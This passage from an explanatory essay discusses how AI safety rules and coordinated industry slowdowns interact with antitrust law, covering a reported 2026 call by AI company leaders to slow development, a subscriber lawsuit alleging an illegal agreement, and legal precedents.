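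Large companies may also influence the rules. If a law copied the leading companies' existing procedures, newcomers would have to follow those procedures even if they had found a better way to make a model safe. A requirement to pass a test is harder to abuse in this way, as long as the tested companies don't choose the test.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Rivals could also agree on a minimum safety standard. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing the development of the strongest models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. If they all kept to a slowdown, none would lose customers to the others by being careful.

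Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them, so subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

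The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. But in July, senior employees at several of the companies had signed a statement explaining why that is difficult, describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The lawsuit now cites the statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The companies may be able to show that they made no agreement, since four people can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. If a court does find an agreement, their safety aim may not help them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

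Courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. Companies that make them save money on research and face less competition from each other, whether or not the public becomes safer. An outsider would also find it hard to tell whether the companies were using a six-month pause for testing or just doing less work.

Agreements about safety methods carry less legal risk than agreements about speed. The card networks wrote the technical standard for chip cards through a company they jointly control, while continuing to compete for customers. AI companies could similarly agree on how to test whether hidden instructions can hijack a model and leave each company to decide when to release. Some risk would remain, since the merchants who sued the card networks over the liability change accused them of conspiring to introduce it.

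Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for such talks but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what they could safely discuss, but private customers could still sue.

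*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law that slowed every developer would therefore avoid their complaint and also bind companies that never joined the agreement. Developers in countries without such a law could carry on as before.
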